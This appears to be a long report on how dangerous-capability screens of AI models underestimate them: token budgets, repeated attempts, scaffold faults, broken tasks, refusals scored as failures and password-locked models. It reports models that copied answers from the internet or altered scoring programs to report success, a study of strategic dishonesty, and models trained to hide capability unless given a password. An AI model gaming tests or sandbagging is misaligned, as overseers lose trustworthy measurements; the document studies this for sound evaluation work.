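Extra attempts help only if each one is long enough to succeed. AISI's June 2026 study is the broadest published measurement of what longer attempts achieve. Its main part tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series (5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The study also includes earlier AISI results from two hacking benchmarks, one run on ten models and the other on five.

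All the models in the main part used the same simple scaffold, and the researchers made it easier for them to keep working:

- Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.
- When the text in a model's working memory passed 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier part, so the run could continue.
- A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. A second model stopped the run if it judged that three or more answers in a row amounted to the same thing.

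In half the runs, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct (or, in the medical test, how many points it had earned). In the other half, it was told only that its answer had been saved. Each task had five runs in each condition. In the hacking benchmarks, models always found out when they had succeeded.

The study then drew a cumulative success curve. A run counts as zero until the point where the model first submits a correct answer, and as one from then on. Averaging all the runs at each token count gives the share that had succeeded by that point. The curve can only rise, and a single long run supplies the result for every smaller budget too, provided that the model would have worked in the same way under a tighter limit. (The medical test gives partial credit, so there the curve uses a run's best score.)

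The researchers compared success at their own cap with success at the budget published evaluations usually allow. Where the usual budget was a range, they used its upper end. The plus-or-minus figures show the spread across models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's cap | Gain in points, all runs | Gain in points, runs without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 8.3 ± 7.5 |
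| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.4 ± 12.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 1.3 ± 1.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |
| Capture-the-flag hacking tasks | 71 | – | 50 million | – | – |
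| The Last Ones (network range) | 1 | – | 100 million | – | – |

For the two large gains, the spread across models is almost as large as the average, so the average is a poor guide to any one model's gain. The FrontierMath figure is also unreliable because it comes from only 12 problems. A gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems, and the researchers note that newer models may have seen some of the problems in training.

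The tiny gain on SWE-Bench Pro doesn't justify a small token budget, because it starts from 16 million tokens, and the invented screen allowed only one million. In its post *More compute, more capability*, the AI Security Institute reports that going from one million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who read only the small gains in the table could easily conclude that tokens don't matter for software tasks, when the usual evaluations had already allowed enough of them.

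HealthBench is the real exception, as all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Humanity's Last Exam is also a question-and-answer test without tools, but the gain there was nearly 12 points, so a test's format evidently isn't enough to predict whether a small budget will do. The researchers add that a different scaffold might produce larger gains on HealthBench too.

Readers of published scores often can't make this check. The researchers reviewed 61 sources of results on these benchmarks and found that 42 didn't state a token limit and 34 didn't state the number of independent attempts per task.

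### Why long tasks fail first

Models do much better on hacking tasks when they have more tokens. In its earlier work with Irregular, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gave the example of a model with 5% success at two million tokens, which might reach 30% at 50 million. It cautioned that it had run too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, and that evidence from METR suggests some software tasks may not benefit in the same way.

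*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on The Last Ones and a smaller industrial range. It found the same steady rise each time the budget was multiplied, with no plateau.

A likely reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, and compared the time a skilled person would need for each with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. The two rose roughly in proportion. Models used thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, and millions on an hour-long task. The scatter was wide, but a token limit does seem to limit the length of task a model can finish.

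A low token limit also restricts what extra attempts can find. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a screen stops each run at one million tokens, then on that evidence the chance of success per attempt, p, is about zero, and 149 attempts will miss the capability just as one would.

### When is a curve still rising?

To decide whether a larger budget would have helped, the June 2026 study measures how steep the success curve is at the cap. It takes the gain from the last doubling of tokens and converts it to a gain per tenfold increase:

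slope at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

The divisor is about 0.301 because a doubling is about 30% of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a model scores 40% at five million tokens and 41% at the cap of 10 million. Dividing that one-point gain by 0.301 gives a slope of 3.3 points per tenfold increase. The study describes a curve as having weak remaining growth only if the slope is below one point, so this one counts as still rising. If it continued at the same rate, the model would score about 44% at 100 million tokens.

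By this measure, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks, as were all six at the cap on TerminalBench. But the threshold is low. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, one extra success in the last doubling of tokens gives a slope of 0.94 and two give 1.9, so a model counts as still improving if just two of its 355 runs succeeded in that doubling. The result shows that these models hadn't reached their limit at 50 million tokens, but it doesn't show that a larger budget would have helped much.

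Small screens measure the slope too coarsely to support the otherwise attractive rule of stopping testing when the slope is flat. In a screen of 50 tasks with one run each, a single late success gives a slope of 6.6 points and no late success gives a slope of zero. No value in between is possible, and luck may decide which of the two the evaluator sees.

A flat curve can also reflect either weak or strong performance. On The Last Ones, the slope was low for both the oldest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability early on, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack.

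### Why a fixed screen gets worse

Newer models tend to gain more from a large token budget. In the June 2026 study, they solved more tasks at the token cap on most benchmarks, and on hacking, FrontierMath and TerminalBench the additional tasks were mostly hard. When a task was within their reach, they also solved it more reliably across runs. Older models more often stopped making progress, so giving them more tokens would have revealed little.

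A screen with a small token budget can understate what a model can do. AISI measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the budget for its hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the most capable models, it rose from roughly two hours to 14.

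Suppose a developer sets the danger level at a 14-hour horizon with a large budget, but screens models with 2.5 million tokens to save money. A large budget multiplied the first model's horizon by six, so the developer sets the pass mark for further testing at one-sixth of 14 hours, or two hours and 20 minutes. That mark is too high for the newer model, which scores two hours on the screen and gets no further testing, even though a large budget would multiply its horizon by seven and put it exactly at the danger level.

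These figures are rough. In May 2026 the longest task in AISI's hacking set took an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon probably goes beyond anything AISI had tested. However, the trend across several models supports the same conclusion. Among models from the past year, AISI found that the horizon grew about 60% faster when measured with the larger budget, so it roughly triples in the time it takes to double with the smaller one.

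However, newer models also need fewer tokens for many tasks that older models could already solve. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest hacking tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. A screen using those tasks and that limit would have detected both models' capabilities. A low token limit is a bigger problem when the danger level depends on still longer tasks, like the network range.

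*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a more moderate picture. It found that performance eventually levels off in every period of model releases and that the gain per token shows no consistent trend over time, but that the largest useful token budget keeps growing. That growth is enough to weaken a screen with a fixed token budget, because the same number of tokens covers a smaller part of the range in which a model is still improving.

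AISI uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to track progress over time. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do, especially recent ones, but the limit keeps results comparable between years. Without it, the best models would score too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. These are good reasons to use a low token limit when measuring trends, but they don't justify using one to clear a model.

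### One long run or ten short ones

A developer with a fixed number of tokens has to choose between a few long runs and many short ones. The June 2026 study compared one run at the full cap with ten independent runs of a tenth the length, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
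| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |

Fresh starts helped a lot on the question-and-answer tests. They helped only a little on the other three, where a model works with tools over many steps, and only when each short run still had a large token budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs beat one long run only when the total reached about 23 to 30 million tokens. The advantage also shrank with newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A screen for long hacking tasks should therefore probably make each run longer first, then repeat the long runs as often as the remaining budget allows.

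The HealthBench gain is probably too large. Another language model scores the submissions. Compared with the agreed scores of two stronger models, its scores were too high by more than 0.2 on a scale from zero to one in 17% of the submissions checked, and too low by that much in 18%. Generous errors matter more when any one of ten runs is enough to pass, because they can turn a failure into a success, while a harsh error does no harm if another run passes. The researchers argue that the errors cancel out, but that reasoning applies to an average score. On Humanity's Last Exam, the scorer wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, so that gain is much more trustworthy.

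### Does feedback flatter the model?

Some of these gains came from runs in which the model was told whether each answer was right. A person would also score higher on an exam with that feedback, and real users often have nobody to provide it. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without, while a larger token budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

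The objection matters much less on the other benchmarks, where most of the benefit of a larger budget did not depend on feedback. The larger budget added 11.9 points on FrontierMath with feedback and 11.4 without it, and removing feedback hardly changed the gains on the two software benchmarks.

But the runs without feedback were scored generously in another way, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct answer once they had found it. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

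Picking the right answer from many attempts can be hard. When Brown and colleagues gave a small Llama model more attempts at mathematics problems, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the best result from choosing an answer by majority vote or with a scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Without the answer key, these methods missed many of the correct answers the model had produced.

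In many dangerous tasks, an attacker can tell when an attempt has succeeded. For example, an attacker knows when they have gained control of a server, and can test an exploit on a private copy of the software as often as the budget allows. For these tasks, counting any success among many attempts is a fair measure of what the attacker could achieve, and telling the model when it has succeeded gives it little information it couldn't get by itself.

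Failed attempts can still hurt an attacker on a live network, where one mistake may alert the defenders. AISI's range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so Mythos Preview's ten attempts carried less risk than a real attacker's would. In biology, someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may discover the problem only after weeks of work, and may not learn which step was wrong. A biology screen that counts success on any of 100 attempts would therefore overstate the help a novice gets, unless the novice can recognise the good answer.

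## Weak scaffolds, missing tools and failures that are not the model's

Extra tokens and attempts can't help a model whose tools don't work. If the scaffold garbles every command, the curve of score against tokens or attempts will be low and flat, as it would be for a model with no ability.

### One run, step by step

Suppose the task is to break into a test server and read a secret file. The model only produces text, and the scaffold turns that text into actions. A fault at any step can ruin the run. Most of the faults in this table come from lists METR (2024) compiled for its elicitation guidelines.

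| Step | What the scaffold does | How a poor one makes a capable model fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Combines the task's instructions with a description of the tools | A bug cuts off part of the instructions, or the description gives the wrong syntax for a tool |
| Tool call | Finds the command in the model's text and runs it | The program that the model needs is missing, or the tool crashes |
| Result | Returns the output or error message to the model | A very long output fills the model's working memory, or the scaffold shortens it and drops the important line |
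| Memory | Summarises earlier steps when the record gets long | The summary omits a password that the model found earlier |
| Retry | Lets the model respond to errors and try again | The model waits for a human's approval, which never comes, or a wrongly set time limit ends the run |
| Submission | Passes the final answer to a grader | The model submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused, or the grader rejects a correct answer |

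Some of these faults are common. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several testing organisations. In many evaluations, errors in using tools account for half or more of the failed tasks, although some of those errors are presumably the model's own. The research group Transluce raised performance on a hacking test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. A scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on HCAST, a set of tasks from METR.

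Rare faults add up over a long task. Suppose one tool call in 50 fails in a way the model can't recover from. About 82% of runs with 10 calls would avoid such a failure, compared with 45% of runs with 40 calls and 13% of runs with 100. A model that could solve a 100-call task in 80% of runs with reliable tools would therefore succeed in about 11%, even though the same scaffold would look nearly adequate on short tasks.

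### What better scaffolds added in 2023 and 2024

An early public example is *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests that Meta published in April 2024 and ran on models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B-Instruct. According to SC Magazine's *Google framework helps LLMs perform basic vulnerability research*, the models scored low at finding basic memory flaws in software, and none came close to passing.

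Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, described trying to have models work through code as a human security researcher would. Their framework, Naptime, let the models reason at length, worked around the models' known limitations and made the test conditions more realistic. A summary of their post, thenote.app's *Project Naptime*, reports top scores on the tests of buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. Results on the harder memory-corruption tests also improved. The original low scores were therefore partly due to the test set-up. Naptime changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

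Gains like this are hard to compare across benchmarks, because ten points on a mathematics test may mean more or less than ten points on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique:

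compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute that went into training the model, and C′ is the training compute that a model without the technique would need to match the improved score. Suppose a model scores 40% on a benchmark without a web browser and 55% with one. If a model without the browser would need five times the training compute to score 55%, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

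Toolformer is a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. On those tests, the gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold, while the fine-tuning took only about 0.1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS, an elaborate agent scaffold, had a gain of more than 10-fold on a programming test, at about 80 times the running cost. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain of more than 5-fold.

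These factors are large compared with the trigger in Anthropic's former policy, which required comprehensive testing after a fourfold gain in effective compute. Leaving one tool out of a screen could hide a larger gain than that. The policy compared a new model with an older one, so the effect of a missing tool cancels out only if it lowers both models' results equally. Davidson and colleagues note that many techniques only start to work once a model is large enough, in which case the missing tool lowers the newer model's results more.

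Davidson and colleagues relied on results from other papers and ran no experiments themselves, so they have little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also often narrow. A calculator may improve a model's arithmetic as much as 20 times the training compute would, without improving its chemistry.

METR's own experiments suggest that better scaffolding has a smaller effect. METR (2024) ran several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy agent tasks, such as fixing a server or building a simple website. With a basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, solved 30%. METR then improved the scaffold for the June version, adding tools for browsing and editing files and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score only to 38%, and the increase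 was not statistically significant.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. That is reassuring for anyone who screens a finished product. However, the tasks weren't dangerous, and there may be more room for improvement in areas OpenAI hadn't worked on. METR also left out some obvious techniques and lacked full access to the model.

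Two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. The ReAct agent did worse even after METR fixed how it handled long outputs and stuck commands, and without those fixes it performed very poorly. An evaluator who uses a well-known scaffold without checking it can easily get a lower score than a few simple tools would give.

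### Do newer models need less help?

Developers now train models extensively to use tools, so a newer model might get by with a crude scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered this prediction in advance and tested it on five recent models. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and combining several steps of reasoning. The study used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each, and compared three scaffolds:

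- ReAct, in which the model alternates between thinking and acting.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which one role divides up the task, another carries out the parts with tools, and a third reviews progress. The same model plays all three.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out in a fresh session.

The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffold. Anthropic's interface sometimes returned an error that the testing software couldn't read, so the last two columns show the Level 2 results with and without the affected runs.

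| Model | Level 1, without affected runs | Level 2, without affected runs | Level 2, affected runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the prediction held for Anthropic's models. Haiku, the least capable of the three, gained the most from a good scaffold, while Opus, the most capable, gained almost nothing. On the harder questions, Opus gained at least as much as Haiku once Starace removed the affected runs. Plausibly, a scaffold stops mattering once the tasks are easy for the model. If so, scaffolds would still matter in a screen for dangerous capabilities, which needs tasks that are hard for the models it tests.

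The software error hid part of the effect, because it mostly affected Anthropic's models when they used the two planning scaffolds. The true gap for Opus at Level 2 is probably between the two figures in the table. The gap is 14 points if Opus would have failed every affected run, and 28 points (84% under Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% under ReAct) if it would have succeeded as often in those runs as in the others.

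Either gap would change the result of the invented screen, where the model solved 18 of 50 tasks and the pass mark was 25. Adding 14 percentage points would raise its score to 25 tasks and trigger escalation. Adding 28 would raise it to 32, above the danger level. Adding METR's eight-point gain from 2024 would raise it only to 22, and testing would still stop.

Part of the gap comes from the tools each scaffold provided rather than how it organised the work. The ReAct version had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it lacked a text editor. Missing tools and poor organisation both lead to a low score, so the distinction hardly matters to a developer running a screen, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know which part to fix. Starace also left the models' extended reasoning switched off to control costs, so even the best scores in the study do not reflect strong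 elicitation.

A crude scaffold mainly saves engineers' time. At Level 2, the weaker scaffold, ReAct, used the model more, averaging 22 tool calls per attempt compared with about six for planner-then-executor. Gemini with planner-then-executor was both the most accurate combination at that level, with 86% correct, and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer.

No scaffold was best for every model. Haiku scored only 23% on the easier questions with planner-then-executor, which had suited Gemini well, and Opus did best on those questions with plain ReAct. Starace suggests running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether a score is fragile. METR's guidelines also call for using whichever version of the agent performs best. As with prompt tuning, a developer should make that choice on separate tasks.

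Starace also cites work that is more favourable to cheap screens. Ndzomga's 2026 comparison of 33 scaffolds found that changing the scaffold makes exact scores hard to predict but leaves the ranking of models fairly stable. If so, a screen with a poor scaffold can still show whether a new model is better than an old one, but not whether it has reached a fixed danger level.

Developers increasingly train their models to work with the developer's own private scaffold, according to research that Kirgis and colleagues cite. A model can then fail in a good public scaffold but succeed in its developer's. Independent evaluators without access to the private scaffold may therefore understate the model's abilities, even if they run their tests correctly.

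### Which failures belong to the model

Someone has to read the failed runs to find out whether the scaffold or the model caused the failures. METR turned this into a procedure in which evaluators improve the agent on a development set of tasks and keep a separate test set for the final score.

They start by giving the model good tools, a way to manage long tasks, and at least basic training in following instructions and using tools. Then they run the development tasks, read the failures and sort them:

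- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the run crashed, the scaffold cut off the instructions, or the model gave up with most of its tokens left.
- A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model misunderstood a difficult technical idea or lost track of its goal.
- A tradeoff has a fix that may cause trouble elsewhere. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that never checks will make more mistakes.

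The evaluators fix all the spurious failures and try to fix the rest. They can stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, once they have dealt with the five most important.

The rules for the test set are stricter. Evaluators may repair a spurious failure and run the task again, patch the problem and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. They must leave real failures alone, and they must decide beforehand whether to patch tradeoffs. The distinction makes sense because an attacker would fix a crashing tool in minutes, so a crash reveals little about the danger. Correcting the model's reasoning during the test would measure the evaluator's ability rather than the model's.

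METR gives a practical test for whether a failure that comes from a model's habits is spurious. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot and correct the mistake, and it should recur in mostly the same form.

In the invented screen, the model failed 32 of 50 tasks. Suppose an engineer reads all 32 records and finds:

- 6 runs in which the scaffold rejected valid commands because of their formatting
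- 4 in which a required program was missing
- 3 that crashed
- 2 in which the model submitted a guess without checking it, with most of its tokens left
- 17 in which the model failed to find the flaw or misunderstood it

The first 15 failures are spurious. The engineer repairs the scaffold and reruns those tasks, and the model solves eight of them. Its score rises from 18 to 26, above the pass mark.

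The method of correction affects the result:

| Treatment of the 15 spurious failures | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 18 of 50 | Testing stops |
| Repair and run again | 26 of 50 | Escalation |
| Drop the 15 tasks | 18 of 35, equal to about 26 of 50 | Escalation |
| Count them as successes | 33 of 50 | Escalation, with a score above the danger level |

Rerunning the tasks affected by scaffold faults is the most accurate choice, because the model would have failed some of them anyway. Counting them all as successes is quick and cautious. Dropping them is reasonable only if the affected tasks were of average difficulty. Long tasks give a scaffold more chances to fail, so the tasks that remain may be easier than the full set.

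METR also lists warning signs that don't require reading every record. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, as do scores that vary widely on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. If the agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, the evaluators may have tuned it too closely to the development tasks. They should also run the whole procedure on a well-known model to check that it scores about as expected.

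At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to do so. This makes it possible to check whether the evaluators tried hard enough, at least for that model.

METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month. The confirmatory test in the invented example also takes a month, so a developer that followed the whole procedure at the screening stage would save little time. The developer can still use the quicker parts in a screen: tuning one scaffold carefully, checking it against each new model, then reading the failures of any model that scores within reach of the pass mark.

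METR published the guidelines before it had carried out a full evaluation with them, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses. An evaluator who labels too many failures as spurious will overstate the model's ability, while one who mistakes a scaffold problem, such as a poor system for summarising long runs, for a real failure will understate it.

### Broken tasks and cheating

Sometimes the task itself is impossible. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, which tests models as airline customer service agents. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed, especially those that better models failed more often. Two language models then reviewed the records, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

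Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer broke the airline's own rules. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. On average, 13 models solved 20.8% of the full set on all five attempts, and 40.0% once the researchers removed the faulty tasks. That implies a rate of under 2% on the faulty ones. If half the tasks in the invented screen were like this, even a perfect model would at best reach the pass mark of 25.

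Requiring success on all five attempts exaggerates the effect of unreliable tasks, and running an airline help desk isn't a dangerous capability. But the researchers' method of finding faults would work just as well on a hacking screen. The language models caught 23 of the 25 faults in one case and 24 in the other, and wrongly flagged 12 and nine sound tasks respectively. Those false reports are acceptable in a screen because a person can quickly dismiss them.

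Evaluators also need to check the records of successful runs, because a model can raise its score without demonstrating the skill the test is supposed to measure. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, some models found the answers in write-ups on the internet. In programming tests, some copied the fix from a later version of the same code. Models have also changed the scoring program so that it reported success, although that may be a worrying ability in itself.

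In June 2026, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon at a 50% success rate of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. If the danger level were 24 hours, the scoring rule alone would determine whether the model was over it.

Counting a cheated run as a failure makes a screen more lenient, because it assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, when it may just have found an easier way. Suppose three of the 26 successes in the invented screen came from answers found on the internet. Counting them as failures lowers the score to 23, and testing stops. It would be better to block access to the answers and rerun those three tasks. If there's no time for that, the developer should escalate the model.

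Reading records at this scale is expensive, because a single run can contain millions of tokens, and the language models that do the reading make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding a particular behaviour in a record is much easier than carrying out the task. They add that reading a few records closely can be more informative than paying for more runs. That seems right for a low score near the pass mark, because more runs won't fix a broken tool.

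### Settings that nobody reports

Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of academic papers covered tools and scaffolds as well as reasoning settings. They used a language model to search 4,766 full texts for the details of each test. 72% of the papers described how the model was prompted, but among papers on models that can use tools, only 5.6% stated whether the model had any tools.

Of the 3,052 papers for which the audit could make the comparison, only 36 (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model. The share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026. It was highest for papers on programming, at 2.4%, and none of the 705 papers on education disclosed all the settings that applied. These figures show how little readers can check, but they don't measure how weak the tests were, because a paper with missing details may still have used good elicitation.

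To illustrate what omitting those details could hide, Gringras and Salahshoor started with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They estimated that nine downgrades, including switching off reasoning, using a weaker scaffold and removing tools, would together reduce it to about 10%. This figure is rough because six of the nine steps are estimates from other comparisons, and the three measured steps also switch to an older model, which accounts for part of the fall.

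## No fine-tuning, and refusals scored as inability

A screen with a good scaffold and a large token budget can still test the wrong version of the model. Developers train the models they release to refuse hazardous requests, and a screen for dangerous capabilities may contain many such requests. If the scoring program checks only for a correct answer, it records a refusal as a failure, the same as a wrong answer.

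*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports an extreme case involving gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the release version scored about 0% because it always refused, while human experts score roughly 20%. After the researchers trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, it scored above the experts. Anyone who downloads the weights can attempt similar training, so the release version's score was almost useless as evidence about the danger.

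### How refusals distort a score

Refusals are rare in some tests. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses), recorded 6 refusals in 648 runs of its attack-writing stages. In OpenAI's hacking tests, gpt-oss never refused. It rarely refused in three of OpenAI's four in-house biology tests, which mostly use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work.

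Other models refuse constantly. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 software vulnerabilities, with three tasks for each: explain the flaw, demonstrate it, and build a working attack. The researchers counted all the attacks as risky, along with the demonstrations that security experts rated as more useful to an attacker. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request. The three open-weight models rarely refused, and completed 59–64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check automatically.

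A screen that counted only completed tasks would give those five closed models zero on the risky tasks and rank them below the open-weight models, however skilled they were. Switching to harmless tasks would only partly fix this, because the same five models also refused 28–62% of the safe requests. Some of those refusals may reflect disagreement about what is safe, since any two of the experts agreed on whether a demonstration was safe only 82% of the time. Saebo and colleagues avoid confusing refusal with inability by measuring willingness and accuracy separately.

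In the invented screen, the model solved 18 of 50 tasks and failed 32. Suppose 12 of those failures were refusals. The developer then knows only that the model would have solved between 18 and 30 tasks if it had tried them all, and 30 is the danger level. Leaving out the refused tasks gives 18 of 38, or about 24 of 50, which is one short of the pass mark. But the refused tasks aren't a random sample, because the model probably refused the ones that most resembled a real attack, and those matter most to the developer.

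*PentestEval* reran the few tasks that models refused, using the same input, and left the refusals out of the capability score. This works when a model refuses occasionally, but a model that refuses every time will refuse the rerun too.

Refusals are also hard to count accurately. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) used a language model as a grader to detect them, and had to rewrite the grader's instructions because it wrongly flagged answers in which the tested model declined part of the request, or declined and then gave general information. In a capability screen, partial answers like these can lower the score without appearing in the refusal count.

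### Testing a version that doesn't refuse

The usual remedy is to test a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) say in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that such a model shouldn't refuse any request and should do at least as well as the release version on uncontroversial subjects. Sometimes the developer trained the model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, so no helpful-only version exists and someone has to make one.

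Training away refusals seems fairly easy for a developer. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks.

A variant's label doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had published by March 2025 and found that Meta's models "without guardrails" still refused some requests, and that Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version without stating how often it refused. A developer that relies on such a variant should therefore publish its refusal rate on the screen's tasks.

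According to the same review, outside evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards in place, perhaps because they couldn't get anything else. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes a helpful-only model as black-box access, the shallowest kind, because the evaluator only sends requests and reads the outputs. The weights never leave the developer's servers, but there is still some risk, since a dishonest evaluator could use the model for an actual attack.

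Evaluators also need enough time to use the access they get. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the European code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators who have only the version that refuses can read the model's written reasoning, if the developer shares it, to see whether the model was unable or unwilling to do the task. Otherwise, the score reflects both the model's ability and the effect of its safeguards.

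That combined score is still useful because it shows how well the safeguards work against the attacks the testers tried. Bowen and colleagues want companies to publish it beside the helpful-only result. If a model is dangerous but refuses reliably, they think a developer may be able to offer it through a restricted interface, though not release its weights.

### What fine-tuning adds to a prompt

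Removing refusals makes a model willing to attempt the task, but it may still do the task badly. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights rather than just its input, so the new behaviour no longer depends on finding the right prompt. A tester can train the model on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), or let it try the task and reward its successes (reinforcement learning).

Models can be sensitive to wording. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who happens to use a bad prompt sees a weak model and can't know that a different prompt would have worked.

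One of GPT-4's evaluators explains in Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4* that the team couldn't fine-tune the model at the time. Instead, they corrected by hand the mistakes they thought fine-tuning would probably remove, then checked whether the model could finish the task. This was a reasonable substitute, but it relied on their guess about which mistakes training would fix.

### Password-locked models

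Testing whether fine-tuning really recovers a hidden capability requires a model whose hidden capability is known. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built some. They trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For each problem x, the training data had two parts:

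- x → the weak model's answer
- password + x + password → a strong answer

The researchers also mixed wrong passwords into the weak examples, so that only the correct password would unlock the strong performance. They then tried to recover that performance without the password, and used the score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

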